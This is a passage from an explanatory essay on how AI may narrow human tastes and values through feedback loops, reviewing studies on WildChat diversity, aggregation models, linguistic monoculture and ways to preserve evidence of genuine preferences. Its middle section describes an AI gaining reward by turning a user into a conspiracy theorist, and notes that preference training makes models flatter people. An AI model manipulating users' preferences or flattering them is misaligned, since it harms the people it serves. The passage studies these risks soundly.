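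Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart the concepts were. Their main measure used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

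By that measure, users' messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over the year, while those to GPT-3.5-turbo became more diverse. Of the six measures for GPT-3.5-turbo, three rose and three fell. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the increases may reflect people learning more ways to use a versatile tool.

The researchers then tested whether the trend bent downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If the newer version had learned from recent users, it might have reinforced their ideas. The main measure bent downwards at all three switches, but results for the last switch varied between measures, and one measure bent upwards. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed towards lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

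These results fit the feedback loop but don't establish it. The researchers knew when versions changed, but they didn't observe a model changing anyone's mind. A new version may have been better at certain tasks and so attracted different requests. Concepts in messages are also a weak guide to values, since people could write about fewer moral topics and still disagree as much about them. A chatbot company could test the loop directly by randomly assigning users to models that were or weren't trained on recent user conversations.

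### What a model of taste would need

The lock-in model would need several changes before it could apply to tastes. First, it would have to include conversations between people, since friends can spread AI's influence or resist it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such conversations to a model in which an AI learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve people's beliefs across different kinds of society when the AI updates slowly, but none do when it updates quickly. Specialised AIs that learn from the people who know most about a topic also help.

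In this model, if the majority outnumbers the minority three to one, putting more than 90 per cent of the training weight on the majority always makes the consensus less accurate. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the two groups are moderately separate.

Acemoglu and colleagues still assume there is a right answer. With or without AI, everyone in their model eventually agrees, so the model can't show whether AI causes people to agree. Taste has no right answer, and two people can know all the same songs and keep different favourites. A model of taste therefore needs something that pulls each person back towards their own preferences.

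*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) includes a pull towards an LLM's style in a mathematical model of writing. Suppose one writer prefers to use figurative language in 10 per cent of sentences and another in 50 per cent. If both give equal weight to their own preference and to an LLM that uses it in 80 per cent, they end up at 45 and 65 per cent. If the LLM's developer keeps retraining it on their writing, they end up at 20 and 40 per cent. The gap between the writers is 20 percentage points with or without retraining.

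The spiral in Castro and colleagues' model doesn't appear here because the writers' preferences keep their styles different. But if each writer's preferred style moved a tenth of the way every year towards the style they wrote in, the gap would shrink to about 7 points after 20 years of retraining. The long-run result therefore depends heavily on whether people have lasting tastes of their own or come to like whatever they are used to.

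None of these models includes the other influences on people's tastes. People get bored and look for something new, and teenagers may avoid the music their parents like. Human artists also produce works that no model would have suggested. These influences could stop the loop, so researchers would need to measure their strength alongside the effect of exposure.

### Which preferences should count?

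If a model can change someone's preferences, even perfect knowledge of them wouldn't show which ones it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob hates conspiracy content and scores his first exposure to it at −100. That exposure changes him, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, an AI that adds up his scores breaks even after two exposures and gains from the third onwards.

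In their formal model, the usual single reward function becomes a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the person's state of mind. Each state of mind can score the same action differently. Developers must therefore choose whose judgement counts, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible choices. Six of them are:

| Whose judgement counts | Why it appeals | What can go wrong |
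|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | The AI gains nothing from changing how it is judged | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The self at each moment | The person having the experience judges it | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The later self | People often judge better in hindsight | The AI can win approval by changing the judge |
| The self that would have developed without AI | People can still change naturally | The AI can't help them develop in other ways |
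| The reflective self | It leaves out mistakes and pressure | Someone has to decide what this self wants |
| Every possible self | No version of the person ends up worse off | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Recommenders designed to maximise long-term engagement come closest to serving the preferences people have at each moment. Standard preference training is closer to serving the preferences people have afterwards, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why models flatter people.

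Serving the earlier self is not a reliable fix, because it would have kept Bob a conspiracy theorist if training had begun after his conversion. Limiting a model to short-term goals gives it less scope to change people, but short-term goals can also cause problems, such as clickbait.

The right choice depends partly on the kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's case could also describe influence that most people would welcome. A listener might hate her first opera, love her tenth and be glad that someone persisted. For taste in music, her later judgement may be good enough, especially if she also heard plenty of alternatives. Later judgement is less reliable for moral views, where a change also affects people who never agreed to it.

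The loop can narrow people's views even if the AI has no incentive to influence them. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the AI only summarises what people tell it. Removing the incentives that Carroll and colleagues describe would therefore deal with only part of the problem.

### Culture that suits AI

In most of these models, the loop moves people towards something many people already liked. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a more radical possibility, in which culture drifts towards what AI can easily understand and spread.

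Culture has always depended on people to pass it on. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful culture could become. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this limit would weaken if AI systems created, selected and passed on much of the culture themselves. A kind of story could then spread because models reproduce it easily, even if people got little from it. AI could also try out new cultural variants much faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones.

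The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Sydney is weak evidence for selection by AI, because people spread the story themselves after finding it strange and funny. Companies have also adjusted their models to prevent such behaviour, so they can still remove a pattern they dislike. The picture loops run by Hintze and colleagues are a better test, because no person chose what to pass on. Certain motifs were favoured in those loops, but they were lighthouses, cathedrals and other things people often photograph. So far, there is more evidence that AI favours familiar human culture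 than that it favours something people wouldn't want.

### Keeping evidence of what people want

Developers' usual checks could miss preferences that AI has shaped. One common check measures how well a reward model predicts ratings it hasn't seen. If all the ratings have shifted in the same way, the model will predict them just as well as before. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the training labels to halve the reward signal, yet this accuracy hardly changed.

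Developers could instead compare new ratings with records from before AI-made culture was common, such as surveys, ratings of human-made works and the works themselves. But recommender systems had already influenced many people's tastes by then, and old records can't show what people think of new kinds of work. A model trained directly on these records would also serve only the tastes people used to have. The records are more useful for detecting changes in taste. If readers' tastes move quickly towards what a model produces, developers should find out why before training the next model on the new ratings.

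The tools for measuring culture need the same protection. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that researchers increasingly measure culture with the same technology that is changing it. A model trained on recent text might rate the variety in a set of stories differently from an older model. Keeping the older model and some human judgements for comparison would help researchers tell whether the stories had changed or only the measurement.

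Developers could recruit raters who rarely use AI as a comparison group today, but these people are unlikely to be typical. Some may avoid AI because they already dislike its style, and others may be older or poorer than most users. They also come across AI-made works without looking for them. A randomised experiment would be more informative. A company could pay a randomly chosen half of a group of regular users to avoid AI-made fiction for six months, then have everyone rate the same stories without knowing who or what wrote them. If the two halves' ratings differed, exposure would be the likely cause.

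Some ratings reflect little lasting preference that AI could influence. In an experiment by Wu, researchers secretly swapped participants' choices between texts, and participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. Ratings also depend on what raters believe about an AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences about self-driving cars depended on what they thought the cars could do. People's ratings could therefore shift as they get used to AI, even if their tastes stay the same.

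*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. In the paper's test, excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Such checks would help separate real preferences from guesses, but they wouldn't show where a preference came from, because someone whose taste AI has shaped for years may answer very consistently.

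Making unusual wishes easier to express would help earlier in the loop, before generic works enter the training data. Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023) reports Martin's suggestion that AI could first ask users a few questions, or offer them two very different versions to choose between. Either would slow people down a little. In the model by Castro and colleagues, such improvements also have to come quickly, because once everyone depends on the AI and its outputs have become identical, even the clearest instructions have no effect.

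Developers could also add more unusual human work to the training data. In one of Castro and colleagues' simulations, where people's tastes had a variance of 1, adding work from the 1 per cent of people with the most unusual tastes kept the variance of outputs at 0.57. Adding work from the half of the population closest to the average kept it at only 0.05, because the AI was already producing similar work.

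This result probably makes the task look easier than it is. Every work in the model is competent, so any work far from the average reflects a real and unusual taste. In real data, such a work could also be spam or bad writing. Editors who know the genre or community would need to tell the difference, because a filter trained on most people's ratings would tend to remove the works that developers were trying to keep.
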